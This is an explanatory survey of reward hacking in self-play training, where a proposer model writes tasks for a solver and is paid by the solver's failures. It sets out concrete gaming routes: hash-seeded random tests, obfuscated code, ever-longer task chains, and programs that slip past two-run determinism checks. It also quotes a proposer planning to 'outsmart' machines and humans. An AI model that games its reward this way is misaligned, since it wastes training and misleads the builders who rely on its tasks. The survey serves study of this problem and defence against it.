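# How models that write their own training tasks game the rewards they are paid

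## How a model is paid for writing tasks, and what counts as gaming the payment

Self-play training improves a language model using tasks that a model writes. One model, the proposer, writes a task, such as a mathematics problem or a theorem to prove. Another model, the solver, attempts the task and learns from the result. The two are often one network under two different prompts, or two copies of one starting model. Researchers also call the proposer a challenger, teacher, conjecturer or setter, and the solver a student or reasoner; earlier researchers called the pair Alice and Bob. The proposer is trained too. It receives a reward for each task, usually a larger one the more often the solver fails, and learns to write more of the kinds of tasks that were rewarded most. Hard problems that teach the solver something get high rewards, but so do ambiguous, malformed or needlessly contorted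 problems that teach it nothing.

Builders use these loops because good tasks are scarce. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model by rewarding correct final answers. They concluded that such training depends much more on hard questions, a reliable way to mark answers and enough computing power than on large-scale human annotation. But people write hard questions slowly. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that methods without labelled answers still need a supply of well-formed questions.

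Self-play can also help a solver work towards problems that are far too hard for it. If every attempt at a problem fails, the solver learns nothing because no attempt earns a reward, but a proposer can write easier problems that lead up to it. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried this on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. After 200 rounds and millions of attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each.

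### One round of the loop

Suppose the tasks are short Python programs, and the solver has to predict what each one prints. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, built a loop of this kind. In outline, a round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. A code executor runs the program on that input and records the output, which becomes the reference answer.
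3. A validity gate admits the task to the training pool or rejects it. This gate requires the program to run without error and to give the same output twice.
4. The solver makes several attempts, and a verifier marks each one right or wrong against the reference answer. The share it marks right is the solve rate.
5. Each right attempt earns the solver 1 and each wrong attempt 0. The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate. Both roles then update.

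Pu and colleagues use eight attempts to estimate the solve rate and groups of sixteen to train the solver. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a loop for long tasks made of many subtasks, also estimates from eight attempts, but it trains the proposer and solver in alternating phases, keeping the solver fixed while the proposer learns. A task that fails its validity check gives the proposer no reward and is never used to train the solver.

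The update in step 5 is reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, each output receives a number, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Many loops use Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. In the form that *RePO* (2025) gives,

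score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If all the attempts at a task earn the same reward, every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. Most loops therefore give the proposer no reward for tasks that the solver always or never solves.

### What the designer wants and what the loop measures

The designer wants tasks with learning value, meaning that training on them makes the solver better at the target problems, the real problems that the proposer did not write. Nobody can tell a task's learning value from reading it. The direct way to measure it is to train a copy of the solver on the task and test the copy, but this adds a training run for every task or group of tasks. Most loops instead reward something that takes less compute to measure.

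The proposer's reward is usually based on the solve rate. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) call their reward "learnability" and define it as the improvement they expect from a task, but they compute it as 1 minus the solve rate, set to zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. Chen and colleagues have no reference answers for their arithmetic and algebra questions, so they measure agreement. They treat the most common answer among the solver's samples as correct (a pseudo-label) and give the proposer a reward of 1 if some but not all of the samples agree. They write that their loop has no safeguard to ensure that questions are "reasonable, safe, relevant, or interesting". In *J-Zero* (2026), a third model acts as judge and grades the solver's responses, and the main part of the proposer's reward is 1 minus the average grade.

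All these numbers measure how the solver performed, and the designer hopes they also reflect how useful the task is. *CompassPlay* (2026) objects that tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the target problems. A verifier does not solve this problem, because it only checks whether an answer is correct, and a worthless task can still have a correct answer.

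### Three tasks that earn the same reward

Take three tasks, each of which the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts.

| Task | Reference answer | Why six attempts fail | What the solver's update strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 7? | 401 | They count some numbers twice or subtract the wrong multiples of 7 | Careful counting of overlapping sets, useful on other problems |
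| A shop cuts an £80 price by 20 per cent and then by 10 per cent more. What is the new price? | £56 | They take the second cut from the reduced price and reach £57.60 | One reading of an ambiguous sentence |
| A program puts "ash", "elm" and "oak" in a Python set, joins them into one line and prints it. What does it print? | oak ash elm | They give the words in another order | One arbitrary order of three words |

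Each task has a solve rate of 0.25 and gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, but only the counting problem teaches the solver anything useful. The group-relative scores are also the same for all three tasks, about +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one, so training updates the solver as strongly on the two worthless tasks as on the sound one. Taking more attempts would measure the solve rate more precisely, but it would not show which task is useful.

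The solver may do the arithmetic in the shop question correctly and still be marked wrong, because the reference answer assumes the other reading. The program's output can change between runs because it depends on the order of a set of three words. That order depends partly on each string's numerical hash, which Python bases on a random seed set when the interpreter starts, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. If all six possible orders are equally likely, a solver that guesses afresh each time matches the recorded order about one time in six, and gets exactly two matches in eight attempts about a quarter of the time. The gate in step 3 would usually reject this program, but two fresh runs will still agree about one time in six.

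### Gaming as a shift that the reward causes

Untrained generators write bad tasks too. At the start of training, Bailey and colleagues' proposer produced output in a usable format only 51.5 per cent of the time. They also drew 5,000 theorems from a public collection that software had translated from ordinary mathematics. After they removed those that a screening model judged impossible to prove because of a translation error, 3,323 remained. No difficulty reward caused these faults, so a validity gate would be useful even if generators never gamed their rewards.

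Gaming is a shift away from that background during training, as the reward moves the proposer towards tasks that score well but have little learning value. The term doesn't imply intent, since maximising the reward can cause the shift without it. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes training a proposer as maximising the expected challenge score of its tasks, minus a penalty for departing from the tasks that the untrained generator would write. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each task's original probability by exp(reward ÷ β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

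An invented example shows how fast this can work. Suppose 2 per cent of the untrained generator's tasks are flawed, each flawed task receives a reward of 0.75, each sound task receives 0.25, and β is 0.1. The ratio of flawed to sound tasks then grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the flawed share rises from 2 per cent to about 75 per cent. If both kinds received the same reward, the share would stay at 2 per cent. Gaming therefore requires flaws that bring higher rewards than sound tasks do. Many flaws do so under a difficulty reward, because they are an easy way to make the solver fail some of the time.

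The wider literature calls this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) first formally defined it as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect proxy. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the full range of possible policies (a policy is a rule for choosing outputs), an imperfect proxy meets that standard only if one of the two rewards is constant, which rules out every proxy of practical use. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds a baseline. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy tracks the true reward well on the behaviour of some starting policy, but optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. In self-play, the natural starting policy is the untrained proposer, so the proposer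 has hacked its reward only if the solver would have learned more had the proposer not been trained. This is harder to show than a change in the tasks.

### What would show the shift

Bad tasks at the end of a run are weak evidence that the model is gaming its reward, because it would have written some of them without that reward. Stronger evidence comes from comparing them with tasks from earlier in the run, from a frozen proposer given the same prompt, or from a second run that differs only in the reward. The comparison must also measure performance on the target problems, since training on odd-looking tasks might still improve it.

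Bailey and colleagues come closest to the whole set. They ran their loop without its quality judge, so that only the solve rate determined the proposer's reward. The share of its theorems whose conclusions joined clauses with "or" rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent in the target set, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver had more solvable theorems to train on than in the run with the judge, yet the projected ceiling on the share of targets it could solve was lower, at 65.5 per cent rather than 67.1. That 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the 1.1 points by which their projections vary. The drifting proposer also still did better than a frozen one, whose theorems the solver soon mastered. The run shows gaming in the sense of a drift, but it does not meet the stricter test in *Correlated Proxies*. A further variant, which also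 stopped showing the proposer any target theorems, did worse than the frozen proposer and no better than training without self-play. Because that variant changed the prompt as well as the reward, the reward may not be the only cause.

*CompassPlay* isolates the effect of the reward more clearly. Its proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a new one. When the reward depended on how closely the new theorem's training effect matched the old one's, near-copies reached 96 per cent of the eligible output by the 75th iteration. When the reward was 1 minus the solve rate, copying fell below 1 per cent by the 40th. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. The reward also determined which fault appeared. The second reward gave the proposer little reason to copy, because it favoured theorems the solver failed to prove and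 the solver could already prove the original.

Other reports are suggestive but less complete, because all their runs trained the proposer. In *SCOPE* (2026), the proposer writes tasks about a source document, and without the gates it turned to generic tasks unrelated to the document. When Pu and colleagues switched off their gate, programs with unstable outputs, like the one that prints three tree names, filled the training pool. The solver's accuracy fell from about 14 per cent to under 1 per cent, even when the executor checked every answer. In a toy language that cannot produce unstable outputs, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy under the same rewards, so the unstable outputs caused the drop. Without a frozen proposer for comparison, however, we can't tell how many of the unstable programs resulted from the reward and how many the model would have written anyway.

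Frozen proposers often do nearly as well as trained ones. Chen and colleagues reached 94.8 per cent on three-digit multiplication when they updated the proposer every five steps and 93.4 per cent when they never updated it. Zhao and colleagues lost only 1.4 points overall by training the solver alone. In short runs, rewarding the proposer therefore brings a small gain, which a modest amount of gaming could cancel. Rewarding it is mainly worthwhile in long runs, where a frozen proposer runs out of useful tasks, but long runs also give the drift more time to develop.

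A builder has to settle six things, roughly in this order, and a proposer under training can exploit an error in any of them:

- the difficulty estimate, which records how often the solver fails but not why;
- the executor behind the validity gate, which can pass a program whose output is not stable;
- the reference answer, which may come from a vote among the solver's own samples when no program can compute it;
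- the proof that a task is solvable, which leaves open whether the task is worth solving;
- the quality judge, itself a model, whose scores the proposer can learn to raise;
- the measure of learning, which depends on the reference problems behind it and, in *CompassPlay*, rewarded copies of them.

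## Choosing a difficulty reward and working out what it pays for

When a program can mark the solver's answers, the builder has to decide how to turn the solve rate, s, into a reward. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues set the reward to 0 if the solver always or never solved the task, and to 1 − s otherwise. They also gave −1 to any proposal that failed the format or validity checks.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, adapted this formula for a model that breaks real software projects and then repairs them. Each bug earns:

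- 1 − (1 + α)s if some but not all of the repair attempts succeed;
- −α if they all succeed or all fail;
- −1 if the bug fails a set of consistency checks.

They set α to 0.8. The reward is then 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs in 1 of 8 attempts, 0.1 for one it repairs in 4 of 8, and −0.575 for one it repairs in 7 of 8.

For valid bugs, this reward is Zhao and colleagues' reward multiplied by 1 + α, with α then subtracted, so it ranks them in the same order even though the numbers look much harsher. In a loop that scores each task against its group's mean and standard deviation, the two formulas give identical scores whenever every task in the group is valid. The penalty α therefore doesn't affect how hard the proposer should make its bugs, only how much more reward a valid bug with a useless solve rate gets than an invalid one, here −0.8 against −1.

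Other papers use different reward functions. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) gave a bug generator a reward of 1 when the repair rate fell inside a chosen middle band and 0 for other intermediate rates. It penalized invalid bugs and repair rates of exactly 0 or 1. *ANCORA* (2026), whose proposer writes specifications for the solver to satisfy, offers a choice between 4s(1 − s) and a reward given only if exactly one attempt succeeds. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) re-ran *Absolute Zero* with a reward that rises linearly to a peak at s = 0.5 and then falls.

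### The solve probability that earns the most

Under the 1 − s formula, the reward rises as the solve rate, s, falls, but disappears when s reaches zero. The solve rate is measured over G attempts, so it can differ from the task's true solve probability, p. If p is tiny, all G attempts will usually fail and the proposer will get no reward, even though the formula seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

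The best value of p takes a few lines of algebra, assuming that the attempts are independent. The average of 1 − s is 1 − p. That average counts a full reward of 1 for the case in which every attempt fails, whereas the loop pays 0, and this case has probability (1 − p)^G. The case in which every attempt succeeds needs no correction, since 1 − s is already 0 there. The expected reward is therefore

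R(p) = 1 − p − (1 − p)^G.

Its slope is −1 + G(1 − p)^(G−1), which is zero when (1 − p)^(G−1) = 1/G. The most profitable solve probability is

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

| Attempts per task (G) | Best solve probability (p*) | Expected reward at p* | Chance that all attempts fail at p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 5% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.5% |

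Wei and colleagues plotted the expected reward for eight attempts and put the peak at around p = 0.2. The peak is actually at about 0.26, for both their reward and Zhao and colleagues', but the difference hardly matters because the curve is so flat near the top. On the 1 − s scale, a task with p = 0.2 gets an average reward of 0.63, compared with 0.65 at the peak. Tasks of quite different difficulty can also get nearly the same reward. A task that the solver gets right 15 per cent of the time and one that it gets right 40 per cent of the time both average about 0.58.

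The curve is steeper on the hard side. Missing the peak by 0.15 lowers the reward by about 0.16 if the task is too hard and by about 0.07 if it is too easy. A proposer that can't control difficulty precisely therefore gets more reward by aiming for tasks slightly easier than p*.

The number of attempts thus affects the target difficulty as well as the precision of the estimate. A builder who raises G from 8 to 64 to get a better estimate also moves the target from about one success in four to about one in sixteen. If the solver still trains on groups of eight attempts, 59 per cent of the groups at the new target will contain no success, and the solver will learn nothing from them.

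The same calculation gives the targets for the other formulas.

| Reward at intermediate solve rates | Source | Best p with 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − s | Zhao and colleagues | 0.26 |
| 1 − (1 + α)s | Wei and colleagues | 0.26 |
| 1 if exactly one attempt succeeds, otherwise 0 | *ANCORA*, main run | 0.125 |
| 4s(1 − s) | *ANCORA*, alternative | 0.5 |
| Straight-line peak at s = 0.5 | Chae and colleagues | 0.5 |
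| 1 inside a band, otherwise 0 | Choi and colleagues | Depends on the band |

The solver's updates should be strongest when successes and failures are evenly mixed, which is the argument for setting the peak reward at a success rate of 0.5. R-Zero, which has no program to supply its answers, also gives its highest reward at about that rate. However, when Chae and colleagues moved *Absolute Zero*'s peak to 0.5, final validation accuracy fell by 2 per cent. They tested one framework on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't establish that a lower target is better in general. It does suggest that builders have little to gain from fine-tuning the peak.

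Whichever formula the builder picks, a task whose marking is partly random can have the solve probability that earns the highest reward as easily as a sound task can.

### How a proposer could set the odds itself

How easily a proposer can exploit this depends on what it is free to change. Wei and colleagues' proposer has a lot of freedom. It starts with a container holding a software project and the packages it needs, and has to work out how to run the tests. It then submits five files: a patch that introduces a bug, a script that runs the tests, a list of the test files, a parser that turns the test output into passes and failures, and a second patch that removes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the bug.

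The loop runs these files through its consistency checks. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. Restoring each changed file on its own must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that each file's change contributes to the bug.

The solver is the same network with a different prompt. It receives the broken project without its version history, so it cannot look up the original code. Its instructions contain the tests that the proposer removed, and it has to make them pass. It gets a reward of 1 if its repair passes all the specified tests and −1 otherwise. The loop also turns failed repairs into new, more complex bugs for the solver, but only once per bug.

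In an appendix, Wei and colleagues analyse the arrangement as a game between the proposer and the solver. In chess or Go, long self-play can produce superhuman play because a player can improve its results only by playing better. They argue that in this game, a sufficiently capable proposer could reach its maximum reward while the solver learned nothing.

The most direct way is to write a test that draws a random number and passes with probability p*. A rule that tests must be deterministic would block this, but the proposer can get round it by seeding the random number generator with a hash of the submitted code. The result is then fixed for any given code but still varies between repairs. If the original code also has to pass, the test can include an exception for its hash.

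Each repair has the same 26 per cent chance of passing, whether the solver has found a real fault or only changed a comment. A better programmer would pass no more often, and the proposer would go on earning its maximum reward. Training still reinforces the attempts that pass, but they pass by luck, so the updates add noise and teach no skill. A solver that can run the test before submitting could beat the seeded version by adding blank lines until the test passes. That would raise the solve rate, but it would only teach the solver to keep redrawing the number.

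Setting the tests in advance does not prevent this exploit. The proposer can put the random failure in the project's own code, then obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver cannot find it. The solver's best response is to leave the code alone. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that the proposer's strategy is not strictly dominant, meaning that it does not secure the proposer's best result whatever the solver does. The solver could damage the code further, which would push the solve rate to zero and reduce the proposer's reward, but it has no reason to because it would lose its own reward too. The same qualification applies to the random test.

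In the system they actually ran, the test files must already exist in the project, and the grader restores the original copies before grading a repair. The proposer therefore can't add a test that fails at random. But it still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and it can edit the code being tested, so it could put a random failure in any of these.

A proposer with less freedom can still adjust difficulty by varying a single feature of its tasks, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision. If the solver finds long multiplication difficult, the proposer can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate reaches p*, then lengthen them again each time the solver improves. In software, it could hide one type of bug under more and more obfuscation. It could also chain moderately hard problems together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver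 succeeds on each link 70 per cent of the time, a chain of four has a solve probability of 0.24. Once the solver succeeds on each link 90 per cent of the time, a chain of thirteen brings that probability back to 0.25.

Tunnel vision is less wasteful than a random test, since the solver does get better at multiplying. But the solver practises nothing else, and once it can't improve further at that skill, it stops learning while the proposer keeps collecting its reward. Tunnel vision is also hard to recognise from the difficulty figures alone. In *Explorer-Zero*, the average number of subtasks the proposer declared rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. The tasks may well have become richer, but a proposer that was merely lengthening a chain would produce the same rise. A builder would have to check whether the subtasks also became more varied.

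Tunnel vision seems the more likely of the two to appear in practice. Models write multiplication problems and multi-part tasks without encouragement, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. An untrained generator would almost never write a test seeded by a hash of the submitted code. In the previous section's invented example, the reward multiplied the odds of a flawed task by about 148, which would still leave a trick that began at one in a billion rarer than one in six million. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that a proposer unaware of its training setup may never devise these strategies, even if it is superintelligent. A proposer that could reason about how the loop calculates its reward would not have to find them by chance.

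### What happened in the runs

None of this appeared in Wei and colleagues' own experiments. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model for 150 steps, using 512 graphics processors and typically eight attempts per bug. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. Throughout training, it scored higher than a comparison model that had the same projects plus human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. The improvement also carried over to a different kind of instruction, since the self-play model had trained only on test patches and the benchmark issues are written in ordinary language.

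The runs are too short to test the argument about where self-play ends up. Wei and colleagues could not scale the training further because the model began to produce gibberish. They suggest several possible causes, including poor settings, the length of the tasks and the nature of self-play.

Their reward ablation casts doubt on whether the difficulty reward had much effect. They trained a second version in which a bug received a reward of 1 if it passed the consistency checks and −1 if it failed, regardless of how often the solver repaired it. Across all 1,231 benchmark issues, solve-rate feedback gave only a slight advantage over this version, which they call largely negligible. Evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified alone is typically about 2 per cent, so the comparison could have missed a small effect, but a large effect over 150 steps is unlikely.

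Wei and colleagues suspect that the feedback is too weak and noisy to learn from. The proposer can learn little from a single number about which feature of a complicated bug made it hard, and the flat expected-reward curve makes this worse. They also think badly calibrated bugs waste computing time without harming the solver. If they are right about the feedback, its weakness could explain why the difficulty reward brought so little benefit and why the proposer did not game it. A clearer signal, from more attempts or a longer run, could make the reward both more useful and easier to exploit.

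The instructions to the proposer made a clearer difference. Wei and colleagues compared three prompts:

- A plain request to introduce bugs gave the worst results. The model tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0.
- Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable gave stronger bugs, because the solver had to work out what the missing code did.
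- Mixing that prompt with one that told the model to undo past changes from the project's history worked best.

The solver improved under all three. With the plain prompt, the proposer still usually made trivial edits, although bugs that the solver always repairs receive a reward of −0.8 and a strong difficulty reward should have moved it away from them. The prompt and the minimum numbers of changed files and failing tests probably affected the bugs' difficulty more than the solve rate did.

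Another comparison tested whether new tasks help, separately from rewarding their difficulty. Training only the repair role, on a fixed collection of valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, did worse than the full loop. Training only the injection role made the model worse at repairs. Writing new bugs as the model changes therefore seems to help, even if rewarding their solve rate adds little. Breaking a project also requires some of the same skills as repairing one, such as finding the relevant tests and working out what the code is for.

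Results from other groups are mostly consistent with a small effect. In *CompassPlay*, a model trained with the difficulty reward averaged 56.9 per cent on coding benchmarks, against 55.0 for a run that trained only the solver role. On mathematics it scored slightly lower, at 47.7 against 48.0. The solver-only figures come from one run, and the proposer in that run still changed somewhat because it shared the solver's weights. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) rewards the proposer for the structure of its optimisation problems, provided they are valid and their code is correct. This reward outperformed both a baseline that used the solve rate and a simple binary reward. A reward can therefore add something to a validity check, at least in a field where the builder knows which structural features to look for. However, the proposer could learn to produce those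 features just to earn the reward.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, rebuilt Wei and colleagues' method on a different 30-billion-parameter model and saw much smaller gains. After a preliminary stage of training on a stronger model's work, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 28.2 to 29.1 per cent over two rounds, a gain smaller than the variation of about 1.3 points between evaluation runs. In a separate diagnostic, they gave the solver four attempts at each of 63 generated bugs. It never repaired 47 of them and always repaired 3, so only 13 gave it anything to learn from. About 75 per cent of the bugs went unsolved, compared with the 16 per cent or so expected if their difficulty had been at the reward's optimum for four attempts. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so those bugs were valid but too hard for the solver. The other 30 may have been very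 hard or impossible to repair.

*Absolute Zero*'s proposer wrote harder questions later in training, as its reward favours. Chae and colleagues sampled 800 of its questions from different points in training and had the trained model and the original one each attempt every question eight times. The solve rates don't show whether the later questions were also more useful.

Choi and colleagues report the closest result to the predicted failure. Their proposer edits correct Python programs so that they fail their tests, and earns the band reward described above, with the repair rate estimated from four attempts. Its bugs became harder for a fixed copy of the solver, as intended. The solver's success on realistic bugs rose at first and then fell, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues conclude that the proposer drifted towards difficult but unrealistic edits,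 since a failing test doesn't show that anyone would plausibly break the program that way. The decline on human bugs is good evidence that the training stopped being useful for them, but less direct evidence of tunnel vision. Showing that directly would require measuring how narrow the generated bugs had become. The contrived theorems that Bailey and colleagues report show a similar drift in mathematics.

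### Limiting how far the proposer can go

Wei and colleagues think the game has a bad end point, so they recommend stopping well before the proposer reaches it. They make three suggestions, none of which is a better formula.

They would base the tasks on large and varied real data, such as many code repositories. Variety matters. A model they trained on only 23 repositories, chosen from the projects in the benchmarks, did no better than one trained on a larger set of other projects. Real data is not enough, though. Choi and colleagues' proposer also started from correct solutions to realistic programming tasks, and its bugs still drifted.

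Choi and colleagues therefore added 900 example bugs, collected from people and from language models, to their loop. Some replaced generated bugs in the solver's training, and the proposer earned a bonus when its edits resembled the examples. Together, these changes raised the average repair rate from 29.1 to 36.1 per cent. The mixed-in bugs alone raised it only to 29.5 per cent, and the bonus alone only to 30.9. Most of the improvement was on bugs from language models. On human-written bugs the rate rose from 63.7 to 65.0 per cent, a difference of fewer than two of the 127 test tasks. When the examples came only from people, the solver did better on human-written bugs than it did with the full mixture, but much worse on those from language models. Choi and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its score on separate validation tasks, which may have hidden some of the late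 decline in ordinary self-play. As few as 50 examples helped, so the collection can be small, but somebody has to decide which bugs count as realistic.

Wei and colleagues next suggest keeping the proposer close to how its instructions make it behave at the start of training. It can still learn to pass the consistency checks and to judge difficulty roughly, but training should stop before it develops tunnel vision. Task quality then depends heavily on the prompt, and their own comparison shows how much worse a careless prompt can be. They give no measurement that a builder could use to decide when to stop.

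They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training keeps drawing on language that people currently use, because two models that only have to understand each other could develop a private shorthand. They ran into different problems when they first tried having the proposer describe its bugs in words. The descriptions copied the test patches, made little sense and collapsed into identical patterns. They instead gave the solver the tests themselves, which are precise but give it no practice in interpreting vague requests.

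Training the proposer helps mainly in long runs, but Wei and colleagues also expect the proposer to find its best strategy in those runs. The larger drawback of their advice is that it protects the solver by giving up the prolonged, unrestricted self-play that made game-playing programs superhuman and was the model for their project.

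## Checking that a proposed task is valid before anyone trains on it

A low solve rate can come from a broken task as easily as from a hard one, so most loops check that a task is valid before adding it to the training pool. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al.) has the standard design for code, in which every task is built from three parts: a Python program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver has to supply whichever part is missing.

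- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that produces the output counts.
- In induction, it sees half of a set of input-output pairs and a short message about the program, and writes a program that must reproduce the hidden half too. The message narrows the choice, because infinitely many programs fit any set of pairs.

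A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all three averaged 46.8 per cent on mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 43.3 for one trained on deduction alone.

A proposed program and input must pass three checks:

1. **Execution.** Python runs the program on the input. The program must finish without an error and return something, which becomes the reference output.
2. **Safety.** A filter rejects programs that use certain modules, including those for random numbers, dates, hashing and starting other processes.
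3. **Determinism.** The program runs twice, and the outputs must match. Zhao and colleagues' formal definition covers every input and any number of runs, but to save computing time they test two runs on the one proposed input.

The validity check determines what the solver trains on more directly than the difficulty reward does. Every program that passes goes into a buffer, even if it earned the proposer no reward. The training loop draws on this buffer when it runs short of new tasks, and shows the proposer six tasks from it as examples when it prompts it for a new one. A faulty program that passes can therefore be used to train the solver several times and give the proposer a bad example.

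### A plan to write a convoluted function

Zhao and colleagues report several instances of worrying reasoning from a proposer based on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. In one from training step 132, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model's stated aim was to design "an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

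Much of the plan follows the instructions. The prompt calls for a program that demands deep algorithmic reasoning, describes the task as an IQ test for a "test subject", and lists difficulty of prediction among its criteria. It also includes an instruction to plan how the program will be challenging. A model that had never received a reward might write something similar, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many such plans appeared at the start of training. They also don't show the program that followed, so we can't tell whether it passed the validity check or taught the solver anything. In the excerpt, the proposer states an aim that the prompt and the reward both favour, but this isn't evidence that the reward produced the aim or that the model meant any harm.

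Two standard measures of code complexity rose during training, although neither was part of the reward. The proposer's programs were also more complex than the solver's programs for the same functions, but the average difference was only 0.27 on a scale where a single if-statement adds at least 1. The variety of programs and answers rose as well, which suggests that the proposer was not only adding clutter.

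### What two runs fail to catch

Zhao and colleagues' determinism check calls the function twice inside one Python process and compares the results. The earlier program that joins three tree names from a set always passes this check, because both calls give the names in the same order. String hashes stay constant within a process, according to Python's documentation as quoted in an online answer titled *hash function in python 3 3 returns different results between sessions*. Running the program in two separate processes would usually reveal that its output can vary.

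The mod_wsgi developers, whose software runs Python applications inside a web server, note that a fixed hash seed can help reproduce test failures that depend on order. In a validity gate, a fixed seed would let through programs whose output depends on hash order, because every run would give the same order even though the solver couldn't work it out by reading the code. A builder should instead run each program under several seeds.

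Other faults get through for different reasons.

| Fault | Why two runs agree | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-dependent order: a program joins a set of words into one line | Both calls use the same hash seed | Separate processes with different seeds |
| Floating-point display: 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004 | The extra digits are the same every time | Accept answers within a small tolerance |
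| Side effects: a program stores an unstable value on its first call and returns the stored copy afterwards | The second call reads the copy | A new process and clean files for each run |
| Rare variation: the output changes in one run in fifty | Two runs agree 96 per cent of the time | More runs, although ten still agree 82 per cent of the time |

The last fault does the least damage, because the recorded answer is right in 49 runs out of 50. The worst cases are programs that give the same output throughout the check, but whose output the solver can't predict. Banning modules doesn't remove them, since a program can use a set of strings without importing anything and can compute pseudo-random numbers with ordinary arithmetic.

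Zhao and colleagues mark deduction answers by comparing Python values rather than text, so a solver that lists a set's members in a different order still gets credit. If the program converts the set to a list or a string, a different order is marked wrong. The determinism check can also reject sound programs. In Python, the value "not a number" never equals itself, so a function that always returns it appears nondeterministic.

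### Training with the gate switched off

The main evidence that the gate matters comes from runs in which Pu and colleagues removed it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the deduction task for up to 700 steps. With the gate off, every response the loop could parse entered the pool, even if its program crashed.

They varied both rewards too. The solver was rewarded either for matching the executor's output or for self-consistency, measured as the share of its 16 samples that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was always 1 minus the solve rate. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' formula, this gives the full reward for a task that the solver never gets right. They measured the solve rate against either the executor's output or the proposer's own claimed output. In the second case, the proposer could get the maximum reward just by claiming a wrong output.

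The same experiment was also run in the toy language, a counterpart to the Python task. The language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression gives exactly one integer. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the toy language.

| Gate | Proposer's solve rate measured against | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy | Twin-language accuracy |
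|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Executor | Matching the executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executor | Agreeing with itself | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreeing with itself | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Matching the executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Matching the executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executor | Agreeing with itself | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreeing with itself | 0.007 | 0.18 |

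On Python, the results depended almost entirely on the gate, not the rewards. The pattern also held on two other kinds of test, predicting inputs and writing code. Pu and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, but a gap between 0.67 and 0.007 that appears in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance. The twin-language figures are less certain because they come from 150 test expressions, which gives each a standard error of about 0.04. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the gains with the gate on are only about two standard errors.

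The solver collapsed in two ways, depending on its reward. When rewarded for agreement, it settled on shared wrong answers. Suppose 10 of its 16 samples give one answer and 6 give another. Each of the 10 gets a reward of 0.625 and each of the 6 gets 0.375, so training strengthens the majority answer whether or not it is right. Once all 16 agree, each gets 1 and the reward no longer changes the solver. Within about 200 steps on Python, the average agreement reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy by nearly 1.0, the largest gap possible. Accuracy also fell in the twin language, so this collapse doesn't depend on ambiguous programs.

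When the executor marked the answers, the collapse was caused by unstable programs, which depended on hash order, floating-point display or side effects. The twin language has no such programs, so Pu and colleagues conclude that a solver marked by the executor does not need the gate there. Their figures leave some doubt, because the matching pair of runs reached 0.61 with the gate and 0.50 without it, again a difference of about two standard errors.

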